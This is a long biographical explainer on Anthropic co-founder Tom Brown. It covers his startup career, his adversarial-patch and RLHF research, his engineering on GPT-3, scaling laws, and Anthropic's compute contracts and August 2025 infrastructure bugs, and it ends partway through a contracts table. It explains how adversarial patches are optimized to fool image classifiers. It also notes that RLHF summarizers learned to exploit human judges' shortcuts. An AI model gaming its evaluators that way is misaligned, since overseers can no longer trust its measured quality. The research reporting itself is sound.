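# Tom Brown: GPT-3, Anthropic and the computing power behind Claude

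## Who is Tom Brown, and how did he get into AI research?

Tom B. Brown is an engineer and a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. He was the first-listed author of the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, the OpenAI system that could learn a new task from a few written examples. As Anthropic's Chief Compute Officer, he is responsible for the chips and data centers the company uses to train and run Claude. In 2026 he became one of the company's main contacts with the US government. He came to AI from web startups and taught himself the subject.

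Readers need a few technical terms to follow his work. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Once trained, it can write, answer questions and produce computer code. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output for a given input, in small steps to improve the predictions. Large models have many billions of parameters.

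Compute is the amount of calculation available for, or used in, training and running AI models. The word also refers to the chips that supply it. Nearly all of this calculation consists of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers. General-purpose processors are slow at this, so AI companies use accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of neural networks. The accelerators relevant here are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

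### MIT and the startups

Brown holds a master of engineering degree from MIT in computer science and in brain and cognitive sciences, according to The Org's *Tom Brown*, an online career profile. His first jobs take some care to reconstruct because machine-made summaries of his 2025 interview with Y Combinator, a startup investor, garble the company names. According to InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, he started work at 21 as the first employee of "Linked Language". Summify's *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025) calls that company "Linked" and his next employer "Mob".

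The first company was almost certainly Lingt Language. *New Language Teaching Software* (Hult, 2009), a notice circulated that February, describes it as an idea two MIT seniors had in a Chinese class. The Phoenix's *With the accent on computer* credits the launch to Justin Cannon and other MIT graduates, and Y Combinator's *Lingt* places the firm in its summer 2009 batch. The sound of the name, the MIT connection and the Y Combinator money all fit. None of the three sources mentions Brown, however, so the identification is an inference.

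"Mob" was MoPub, a mobile advertising company that Twitter later bought for $350 million. Y Combinator's *Grouper* describes Brown as an early employee there. He then helped found two companies. Y Combinator lists him as a founder of SolidStage, which sold "sysadmin as a service", setting up and monitoring servers for companies that had no administrator of their own. The other was Grouper, which arranged drinks between two groups of friends, typically three men and three women. Brown founded it with Michael Waxman and was its chief technology officer.

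SolidStage and Grouper were both in the winter 2012 batch, if the directory entry reproduced in *SolidStage* is right, and Grouper had been running in New York since the summer of 2011. Brown most likely left SolidStage for Grouper around that time, but neither listing dates his involvement. Both companies are now inactive.

In *How I made the switch to AI research*, Brown says he spent eight years building web startups between MIT and 2015, and grew one company to thirty people. He started at Lingt in 2009, only about six years before 2015, so he may be counting work from his student days or rounding up.

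### From self-study to OpenAI

Brown says he began to think about leaving ordinary engineering in 2014, after a few friends told him that AI might reach human-level intelligence within fifty years. The idea seemed crazy to him, but he thought that if it came true it would be "the biggest, most important thing that ever happens to humanity". He told the story in September 2026, during a public conversation with Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The fullest account is *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026), by the news agency IANS, though its headline is wrong that Brown is the chief executive.

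Brown says he wanted to help with AI research in 2015, and the first steps felt daunting because moving into research meant starting his career over. A friend sent him to South Park Commons, a shared space, then in its early days, for people beginning something new. According to Summify, he spent about six months studying full-time after leaving Grouper. He took machine learning courses, learned the underlying mathematics, and did projects on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model from a given dataset. He had once earned a B-minus in linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that neural networks depend on most, and some of his peers doubted the plan.

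OpenAI opened at the end of 2015 as a small research organization. Brown knew some of the people involved and offered to help with tasks such as building a StarCraft environment, which is software that lets a learning program play the video game. He told Lutnick that he joined as "one of the first 20 employees, basically, to do engineering work".

What he did next is less clear from the published accounts. IANS and Summify take him from OpenAI to Anthropic with no stop between. The Org adds a job at Google Brain, then one of Google's AI research groups, but gives no dates for it or for OpenAI. The affiliations printed on his papers are better evidence:

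- June 2017: *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, gives OpenAI or DeepMind as the institution of every author except Brown, who has only a private Gmail address.
- December 2017: *Adversarial Patch* (2017), by Brown, Mané and colleagues, gives him a Google address.
- September 2018: *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), by Brown, Carlini and colleagues, places him at Google Brain.
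- September 2019: *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, places him at OpenAI.

So he was at Google Brain between two periods at OpenAI. The evidence for the first period is his own recollection, which is credible because OpenAI, then nearly three years old, would hardly have been hiring its twentieth employee after September 2018. The exact dates of that period are unknown. The Gmail address suggests, but does not prove, that he had already left by June 2017, and he could have returned at any time in the year before September 2019.

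### The printed sticker

At Google, Brown worked on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a neural network err. The usual target was an image classifier, a network that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes. Most earlier attacks altered every pixel of a picture by an amount too small for a person to notice. These attacks only worked if the attacker could edit the particular picture being classified.

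In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues gave up on subtlety. They replaced one part of the image outright with a bright, strange-looking patch, and they designed the patch to work in any scene. The procedure begins with a target class, such as "toaster". A program takes a random photograph, rotates and rescales the current patch at random, pastes it at a random position, and reads off the probability that the classifier assigns to "toaster". It then works out how each pixel of the patch should change to raise that probability, changes it slightly, and repeats the process with another photograph. In symbols, the finished patch is

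$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

where $A$ pastes patch $p$ into image $x$ at location $l$ after transformation $t$, and $\hat{y}$ is the target class. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over images, transformations and locations. Because the average runs over all three, the patch cannot come to depend on any one background or angle, and an attacker can print it without knowing where anyone will use it.

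In the best-known demonstration, the researchers photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, a standard classifier, labeled the photograph "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labeled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence. The demonstration used a single scene, and VGG16 was one of the five networks they had used to optimize the sticker.

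The team tested the patches systematically by digitally pasting them at random places into 400 random test images for each patch size, then plotting success rate against size. They compared patches optimized on the networks under attack, a patch optimized on four networks and tried on a fifth, and, as a control, an ordinary picture of a toaster. All the optimized patches did far better than the toaster picture. Attacking an unseen network, across all images and positions, took a much larger patch than attacking one known image and network. Patches disguised with a tie-dye pattern and a peace sign kept much of their effectiveness. The attack was weaker outside the laboratory's own networks, and the printed sticker worked on a commercial image-recognition app only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

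Brown and colleagues suspected that the patch worked because a classifier must give one label even to a photograph of several things. The classifier would then learn to find the most conspicuous object, and the patch is more conspicuous to the network than any real object. They also pointed out that most defenses dealt only with small changes to an image, although an attacker doesn't need to be subtle when no human is supervising the system.

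Patch attacks became their own research field. *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022), a survey, credits Brown's team with the first patch produced by training and describes later variants, including smaller patches and some that look like QR codes. Defenses came more slowly, and in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues easily broke most of the existing ones and proposed the first with a mathematical guarantee.

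### A contest with birds and bicycles

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* took the same criticism further. Researchers had been measuring robustness against attackers who could change each pixel only within a fixed limit. Brown and his colleagues calculated that such attacks cover a tiny share of all possible images. They wanted a classifier that never makes a confident mistake on any image, and they proposed a contest with prize money to find one.

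The task, telling a bird from a bicycle, was deliberately easy for people. A defender submits a model that answers "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". A model that always abstained would never be wrong, so each entry must first correctly classify at least 80% of a private set of ordinary images. The attacker receives the model's code and parameters and may submit any image. A single image breaks the defense if at least three human judges are all certain that it shows, for example, a real and complete bicycle, while the model confidently answers "bird". The first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize pool, and successful attackers would get the other half. The organizers had not yet set the size of the pool, and they barred themselves from winning prizes.

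The challenge began with a warm-up round of three fixed attacks. The organizers knew the round's limits and published a sham defense, a few lines of code that added random noise and hid the model's confidence scores. It stopped two of the three attacks without making the classifier more robust. Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* opened the warm-up to outside entries and listed Brown first among the team.

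The main contest appears never to have started. In the project's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, Google Brain's baseline scores 1.6% against one of the three fixed attacks and 4% against another. A December 2019 entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scores 100% against all three. The organizers wrote that they were verifying this result and preparing to launch the full contest, and their notice is still up. Brown was back at OpenAI by the time of that entry.

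### Learning from human comparisons

The remaining two papers, which Brown co-authored but did not lead, are on a different subject: reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward usually comes from a formula, such as the score in a video game, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that scrambles an egg, and they warn that a crude formula may lead to behavior that scores well but isn't what the person who wrote it wanted.

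Their solution was to learn the reward from human judgments. Three processes run side by side. The program acts in its environment and tries to maximize a predicted reward. A person watches pairs of clips of its behavior, each one or two seconds long, and marks which is better, or that the two are equally good, or that they cannot be compared. A second neural network, the reward model, adjusts its parameters to agree with those judgments and supplies the predicted reward to the first process. The link between rewards and judgments is a formula for the probability that the person prefers clip 1 to clip 2:

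$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

Here $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. If the totals are equal, the probability is one half, and if the first is higher by 1, it is about 73%. Chess ratings work similarly, in that the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, since human judges sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

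The method needed little human effort. Contractors took three to five seconds to make each comparison, and 30 minutes to five hours of their time was enough for most of the simulated robotics tasks and Atari games in the study. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand. They also tried to improve the method by choosing the clips on which the predictions of several copies of the reward model differed most, but this made the results worse on some tasks.

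Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models, with people comparing passages of text instead of video clips. The models gave good results after 5,000 comparisons when the task was to continue a text in a positive tone or in physically descriptive language. Summarizing was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models mostly copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. The human judges rated these summaries very highly, but the researchers suspected that the judges relied on simple rules of thumb and that the models had learned to exploit them.

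Brown is third of six authors on the first paper and fourth of eight on the second. Those positions indicate a real contribution but not which parts of the work were his, and neither the idea nor the results can be credited to him individually. The technique, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, became a standard stage in training chat assistants, including ChatGPT and Claude.

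## What did he do on GPT-3?

Brown helped write the software that trained GPT-3, ran training experiments, helped build the tests and co-wrote the paper with 30 others. The project was based on a prediction by two of his colleagues that a language model would keep improving by a predictable amount if OpenAI made it much larger and trained it with far more compute.

### The scaling bet

The prediction rested on *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020), which examined how a model's loss depends on its size, data and compute. The study covered models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text.

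Loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token in a text. The loss for one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, and the loss for the text is the average over all its tokens. A model that assigned a probability of 1 to every correct token would have a loss of zero.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows power laws. Each time compute grows tenfold, the loss shrinks by the same percentage, provided that the model and data grow too. Likewise, each doubling of the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. The proportions of the network hardly mattered. The researchers knew that the loss had to level off above zero, but they saw no sign of this in the range they tested.

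Brown was one of the ten authors. According to the paper's credits, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research. Brown, Rewon Child, Scott Gray and Alec Radford wrote the optimized version of the Transformer used in the experiments. The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all language models.

GPT-3 extended the trend by another factor of a hundred in compute. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, plotted the loss of their models against training compute and found that the points still lay close to a power law. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, another paper with Brown among its authors, print the constants of that line:

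$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C}{3.47\times10^{8}}\right)^{-0.048} \approx 2.57\,C^{-0.048}$$

Here $C$ is compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine performs in a day at $10^{15}$ additions or multiplications a second, or about $8.64\times10^{19}$ operations.

Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.048}$, or 0.895, a fall of about 10.5%. The line gives a loss of about 1.94 at a tenth of GPT-3's training compute and about 1.73 at the full amount. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token therefore rises from about 14% to about 18%. Halving the loss would take nearly two million times as much compute.

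So the gains were dependable but very expensive, and the formula doesn't link a given loss to a given skill. OpenAI was betting that the trend would continue at a scale nobody had tried, and that somewhat better prediction would make a model noticeably better at picking up new tasks. The largest comparable model at the time had 17 billion parameters. Doubling model size had recently added only 1.5% on a test called LAMBADA, and some researchers had concluded from this that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

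The bet succeeded on the first point, as Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight bend in the scaling curve. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on GPT-3, says the result surprised most observers, many of whom had expected diminishing returns from such a large increase in size.

### Fitting the model onto the chips

A Transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large tables of parameters. GPT-3 has 96 layers and represents each token inside them as a list of 12,288 numbers. Kaplan and colleagues estimate the parameter count as 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of that list. This gives 174 billion for GPT-3. The vocabulary tables add most of the rest, and the total is usually rounded to 175 billion.

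The team trained the model on 300 billion tokens. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team cut the archive from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, using a classifier that favored pages resembling a collection of better writing. They added books, Wikipedia and pages that Reddit users had linked to, and they sampled the better sources more often. During training, the model processed Wikipedia 3.4 times, on average, but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text.

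The compute bill follows from a short sum. To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes six operations per parameter per token:

$$6 \times (1.75\times10^{11}) \times (3\times10^{11}) = 3.15\times10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Dividing by $8.64\times10^{19}$ gives about 3,650 petaflop/s-days. The paper's figure is 3,640 because it is calculated from 174.6 billion parameters. Both figures leave out the attention operation, which relates tokens to one another and usually adds less than 10%.

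OpenAI trained all the models on Nvidia V100 GPUs in a cluster that Microsoft provided. *Carbontracker* (2020) estimates that training GPT-3 would take 27,956 days, or about 77 years, on a single V100 running at its top speed. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) reports that the training used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity, and that OpenAI measured an average draw of 325 watts per processor. Dividing the total energy by the power per processor gives about 165,000 chip-days, or somewhat fewer after allowing for cooling. By that estimate, the chips did useful arithmetic at between a sixth and a fifth of their top speed. They spent much of the remaining time moving data and waiting for one another, which is why the training software matters so much to the cost.

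Memory was a separate problem. Each parameter takes two bytes at the precision OpenAI used, so 175 billion of them take 350 gigabytes. A V100 had 32 gigabytes at most, so just holding the finished model would take eleven chips. Training needs more memory, because the program must also keep a proposed correction and two running averages for every parameter. At two bytes each, the parameters and these extra values take 1,400 gigabytes, or 44 full chips, before counting any intermediate results.

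The team therefore used model parallelism, which means splitting one model across many chips. They split it both within layers and across layers to keep the traffic between machines low, because every exchange takes time. Within a layer, each chip holds one block of a parameter table, multiplies the input by that block, and exchanges results with neighboring chips. Across layers, one group of chips holds the first part of the stack and passes its output to the group that holds the next part. The engineers also chose the exact dimensions of the network to spread the work evenly over the GPUs. They were free to do this because the scaling study had found that a network's proportions barely affect its loss.

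According to Summify's machine-generated summary of Brown's 2025 interview, the engineering behind GPT-3 also included a critical move from Google's TPUs to GPUs, and Brown was instrumental in it. The paper confirms only that the models were trained on GPUs. Code tuned for one type of chip runs poorly or not at all on the other, so such a move would have meant rewriting much of the training software.

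### What the model could do

Before GPT-3, researchers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labeled examples. Brown and his colleagues kept the model's parameters fixed after the main training and specified the task entirely in the prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, and one-shot prompts added one worked example. Few-shot prompts could include as many examples as fit in the 2,048 tokens the model could read at once, typically 10 to 100.

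They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and tested them on more than two dozen datasets. Comparing the eight sizes let them see whether an ability grew with scale. Scores generally rose with size, and few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot scores.

The three tests below show how uneven the results were. Figures are percentages of correct answers. "Lookup" means a system could search a collection of documents while answering, which GPT-3 could not.

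| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 with lookup, 60.5 without |
| LAMBADA | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 with lookup, 36.6 without |

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 beat fine-tuned systems without any task-specific training. Given a few examples, it also beat a system that could look things up.

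LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, chosen so that a reader needs the whole passage to guess it. A language model has no indication that the answer is exactly one word, so it also assigns probability to longer continuations. The researchers addressed this by writing the examples as fill-in-the-blank exercises. The format raised the largest model's accuracy by 10 percentage points but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20. It also lowered accuracy when there was only one example, so the one-shot score is below both the zero-shot and few-shot scores.

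On Natural Questions, which draws on finer details in Wikipedia, GPT-3 stayed well behind fine-tuned systems. It did even worse on ANLI, in which a model must decide whether a passage supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. People wrote the ANLI examples to trip up language models. With examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored between 34.0% and 40.2% on the test's three parts, where guessing would score about 33%. On RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading exams, it got 58.5% on the middle-school questions and 46.8% on the high-school ones. On QuAC, a test of conversational questions about a text, it scored 44.3 out of 100 for overlap with the reference answers. The paper presents ANLI, RACE and QuAC as weak spots.

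The paper's title calls this few-shot "learning", but the results don show how much the model learns from the prompt. It may work out a new task from the examples, or it may recognize one that appeared many times in its training data. Brown and colleagues said explicitly that they did not mean their terms to imply either answer.

The training data also had a flaw. Text collected from a large part of the web may include the answers to the tests later given to the model. The team tried to prevent this by searching the training text for any run of 13 words that also appeared in a test, and cutting out the matches with some of the surrounding text. A bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. The team left the overlaps in because training the model again would have cost too much.

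Instead, they measured how much the overlap affected the scores. They dropped several tests that were almost entirely in the training data. For the others, they rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that shared no long run of words with the training text. Its score fell from 86.4% to 86.0% on LAMBADA, rose from 71.2% to 71.3% on TriviaQA, and fell from 82.3% to 79.3% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The main results therefore do not depend on copied test questions, although a search for matching words would miss any question that a web page had paraphrased.

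### Brown's share of the credit

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, lists Brown first but marks him as an equal contributor with Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah. He is the lead author only in the sense that his name comes first, which doesn't show that he led the engineering.

A statement at the end of the paper lists who did what, and Brown's name appears in four of its entries:

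- He and six others implemented the large-scale models, the training infrastructure and the strategies for model parallelism.
- With Dario Amodei, Mann and Ryder, he conducted the pre-training experiments. Pre-training is the long main run in which a model learns to predict text.
- He was one of eight people who built the test tasks and the software that ran them.
- He was one of ten who wrote the paper.

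His name comes first in the entries on infrastructure and pre-training. Neither list is alphabetical, so the order may reflect who did the most, but the statement doesn't explain it.

Other people got credit for the ideas. Kaplan and McCandlish "initially predicted that a giant language model should show continued gains" and used the scaling laws to guide decisions about model and data size. Radford first showed that few-shot learning occurs in language models. Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic with Brown, "designed and led the research".

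Many people shared even the engineering work. Child and Mark Chen developed an early version of the model-parallel strategy. Prafulla Dhariwal wrote an early version of the codebase and the memory optimizations, Gray wrote the fast GPU routines, and a group of six tuned OpenAI's clusters. The statement uses the word "led" for Amodei, McCandlish and Jack Clark, each for a different part of the project, but never for Brown. The published record shows only that he was one of the main engineers and the first-named of those who built the training system, though he may well have led the engineering in practice.

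### The same result for less compute

In May 2020, the same month as the GPT-3 paper, Brown co-wrote *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a study of how much less compute an old result needs as methods improve. Hernandez and Brown set a target of 79.1% accuracy, the level reached by AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. They counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the network's top five guesses. They then trained later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each one needed to reach that accuracy.

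By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It reached the target after 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, chips improving at the pace of Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient, which multiplies the gain from better networks.

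The figure of 44 is sensitive to training choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Changing the training schedule of the newer networks often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. According to a footnote, Danny Hernandez led the research, and Brown "paired on initial experiments, scoping, and debugging".

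In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The rate in Hernandez and Brown's earlier study works out at about 1.7-fold a year, or 2.4-fold with Moore's law included.

But the two rates measure different things. Hernandez and Brown counted the operations needed to train an image classifier and deliberately left out hardware and prices. Epoch AI measured the price of getting answers from a finished language model, which also falls with cheaper chips, smaller models and competition between sellers. Estimates of how fast that price falls vary enormously with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one earlier finding that prices for a given level of performance fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, and another of 24.5-fold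 on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on a second. Both rates support Hernandez and Brown's general point that hardware figures alone understate how fast AI advances.

### What the Chinchilla paper corrected

GPT-3 turned out to be an inefficient use of compute. Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Under their formula, ten times the compute meant a model about 5.5 times as large, trained on only 1.8 times as much text. OpenAI followed this advice, which is why GPT-3 was so large for the amount of text it was trained on.

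Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with more than 400 models and found instead that model and data should grow in equal proportion, so ten times the compute means about 3.2 times as much of each. They traced part of the error to the schedule Kaplan and colleagues used for training. Engineers make smaller adjustments to a model toward the end of a run, which brings the loss down. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for all their models, so the loss they read off partway through a long run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to stop at that point. That distorted their estimate of how the best model size grows with the budget. Most of their models were also small, and the true relation curves slightly at larger sizes.

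To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many as Gopher. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tasks. It also beat GPT-3, but that comparison is less controlled because Chinchilla used nearly twice as much compute, by the six-operations rule.

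Chinchilla used 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 used 1.7. At Chinchilla's ratio, GPT-3's training compute would have produced a model with about 51 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens. Its parameters would have taken up roughly 100 gigabytes instead of 350, making the model easier to split across chips and cheaper to run.

The basic bet survived the correction, since more compute still lowered the loss predictably. The mistake also wasn't Brown's in particular. Kaplan and McCandlish guided the choice of model and data size for GPT-3, and Henighan and colleagues, including Brown, had found nearly the same preference for large models in images, video and mathematics. Developers have since moved further in Chinchilla's direction. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, the ratio of 20 is best only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed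 training budget, and many developers now deliberately train small models on far more text than that because small models are cheap to run.

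## What does running compute at Anthropic involve?

Eight people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in January 2021. Six of them had worked on GPT-3: Brown, Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Sam McCandlish. The other two were Daniela Amodei and Christopher Olah. Anthropic usually counts seven co-founders, including Brown but not Mann. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes a footnote from the company's October 2026 filing to go public that describes Mann as "often referred to as a co-founder". A spokesperson said it was still fair to call him a co-founder.

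Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single "Class F" share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The Founder LLC, a holding company formed by the co-founders, owns the share. Dina lists Brown among its seven members, so he helps decide how to vote the share. The share pays nothing and carries no vote on the majority of the board, which a separate trust elects. Anthropic kept these terms in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

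Brown's title is Chief Compute Officer, although the cover of the filing lists him without a title among "our five other co-founders". He shares responsibility for compute with Rahul Patil, whom Anthropic hired as chief technology officer to lead engineering for compute, infrastructure and inference, among other things. The contracts and systems described below are the company's work, and Brown's share in each is mostly unknown.

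### From a forecast to a running model

The work starts with forecasting how much compute Anthropic will need several years ahead. The company then contracts for chips and electricity, and builds data centers or rents capacity in other companies' buildings. Its engineers write the software that makes Claude run on the chips. The company also has to divide the capacity among research experiments, training new models, and inference (running finished models for users).

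The industry measures large data center capacity in gigawatts, or billions of watts. Based on Patterson and colleagues' figure for the electricity used to train GPT-3, a one-gigawatt site at full power would use the same amount in 77 minutes.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that roughly a quarter of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers and most of the rest to research and training. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, reports that the company spent 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue on compute and infrastructure in those six months, or about $9 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion over the same period. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion for research computing alone, which is more than the total compute bill implied by Zinner's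 figures. That figure probably includes other research costs.

Forecasting is hard because Anthropic must order capacity years before it knows how much revenue it will bring. Dario Amodei described the problem in December 2025, in remarks reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic may lose customers to competitors if it buys too little capacity, and may not have the revenue to pay if it buys too much.

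A company that runs short of compute can limit how much each customer uses, turn customers away, or buy more capacity at short notice. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that in the third quarter of 2026 it took delivery of $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its long contracts. That was about half of the quarter's compute bill. Compute cost 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents the quarter before, and the company named the short-term purchases as a main cause of its $567 million operating loss.

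OpenAI had already accused Anthropic of a "strategic misstep to not acquire enough compute", according to GeekWire's *Amazon doubles down on Anthropic with $25B investment*. OpenAI is a competitor with an interest in saying so, but the third-quarter figures give the charge some support.

Buying too much compute can waste money because Anthropic's main cloud contracts set minimum payments that it owes even if the chips sit idle. Amodei said the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay if demand is lower than expected. Taken literally, that means demand should exceed the planning scenario about nine times in ten. Anthropic may then have to make expensive last-minute purchases.

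### Three kinds of chip

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium, mostly for practical reasons. No single supplier can deliver enough chips, so using all three lets the company buy more. Having alternatives also helps it bargain, though that advantage has shrunk now that Anthropic has promised Google and Amazon minimum payments into the 2030s.

The chips also suit different work. Training a large model needs very fast links between thousands of chips. Inference produces one token at a time, and the chip must read the model's parameters from memory for each token, so memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built over several years to decide which chips and which cloud each job runs on. Forlini also lists GPUs from AMD, a competitor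 of Nvidia, as a fourth type of chip.

Supporting several types of chip requires a great deal of duplicated engineering, because programmers write separate low-level routines for each one. The company has to split its specialists among the platforms, and an improvement on one may be useless on another. It also has to make sure that Claude behaves the same way on all of them. When an answer goes wrong, the fault may lie in the model, in the code for one chip, in the chip maker's own software, or in the system that chose where to send the request.

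### The bugs of August 2025

Anthropic had to diagnose several such faults at once in the late summer of 2025, when users complained that Claude's answers had gotten worse. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), published on September 17, Anthropic blamed three overlapping bugs and said it never lowers quality because of demand or server load.

One was a routing error. From August 5, the system sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of the model's requests. On August 29, a change in how the system spread requests across servers made the error far more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of the model's requests went to the wrong servers. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same servers as the first, so some users kept getting poor answers while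 others noticed nothing.

Another bug came from a faulty setting that Anthropic introduced on TPU servers on August 25. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A user who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, or an obvious syntax error in code.

The remaining bug was the hardest to find. To write each token, Claude calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then picks at random from the most likely ones. Finding the most likely tokens is slow when the list is split across many chips, so Anthropic used a faster, approximate method on TPUs. The compiler, which translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip, had a flaw that sometimes made this method return completely wrong results.

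An earlier workaround had hidden the flaw. In 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token occasionally vanished from the list. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so different steps could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the flaw in the approximate method. The flaw appeared only with certain models and certain numbers of requests processed together, and it could appear or disappear when engineers changed unrelated code or turned on debugging tools. Anthropic switched to the exact method, even though it was slightly slower.

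The fixes took weeks. FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Unveils Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude's Performance Issues* lists them in order:

- **September 2:** Engineers reversed the faulty TPU setting.
- **September 4:** They corrected the routing on Anthropic's own service and reversed the change that had exposed the compiler flaw for one model, Haiku 3.5.
- **September 12:** They did the same for another model, Opus 3.
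- **September 16 and 18:** They finished the routing fix on Google's cloud and then on Amazon's.

Engineers were still learning how far the damage went on September 12, when they added Opus 3 to the public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). Several things had slowed them down. Anthropic's routine tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

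Running Claude on three hardware platforms mainly made the bugs slower to find and fix, because there were more places to look and more versions to repair. The routing error could have happened with a single type of chip, and the other two bugs could have occurred at a company that used only TPUs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside engineers took the episode as a sign of how hard it is to run one service on three platforms, which is only partly fair.

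### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

The largest contracts date from late 2025 and 2026. The table combines terms from Zinner's account of the October filing with newer figures from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which covers a November 2 amendment.

| Supplier | Signed | Size | Term | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cloud hosting | March 2026, later amended | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
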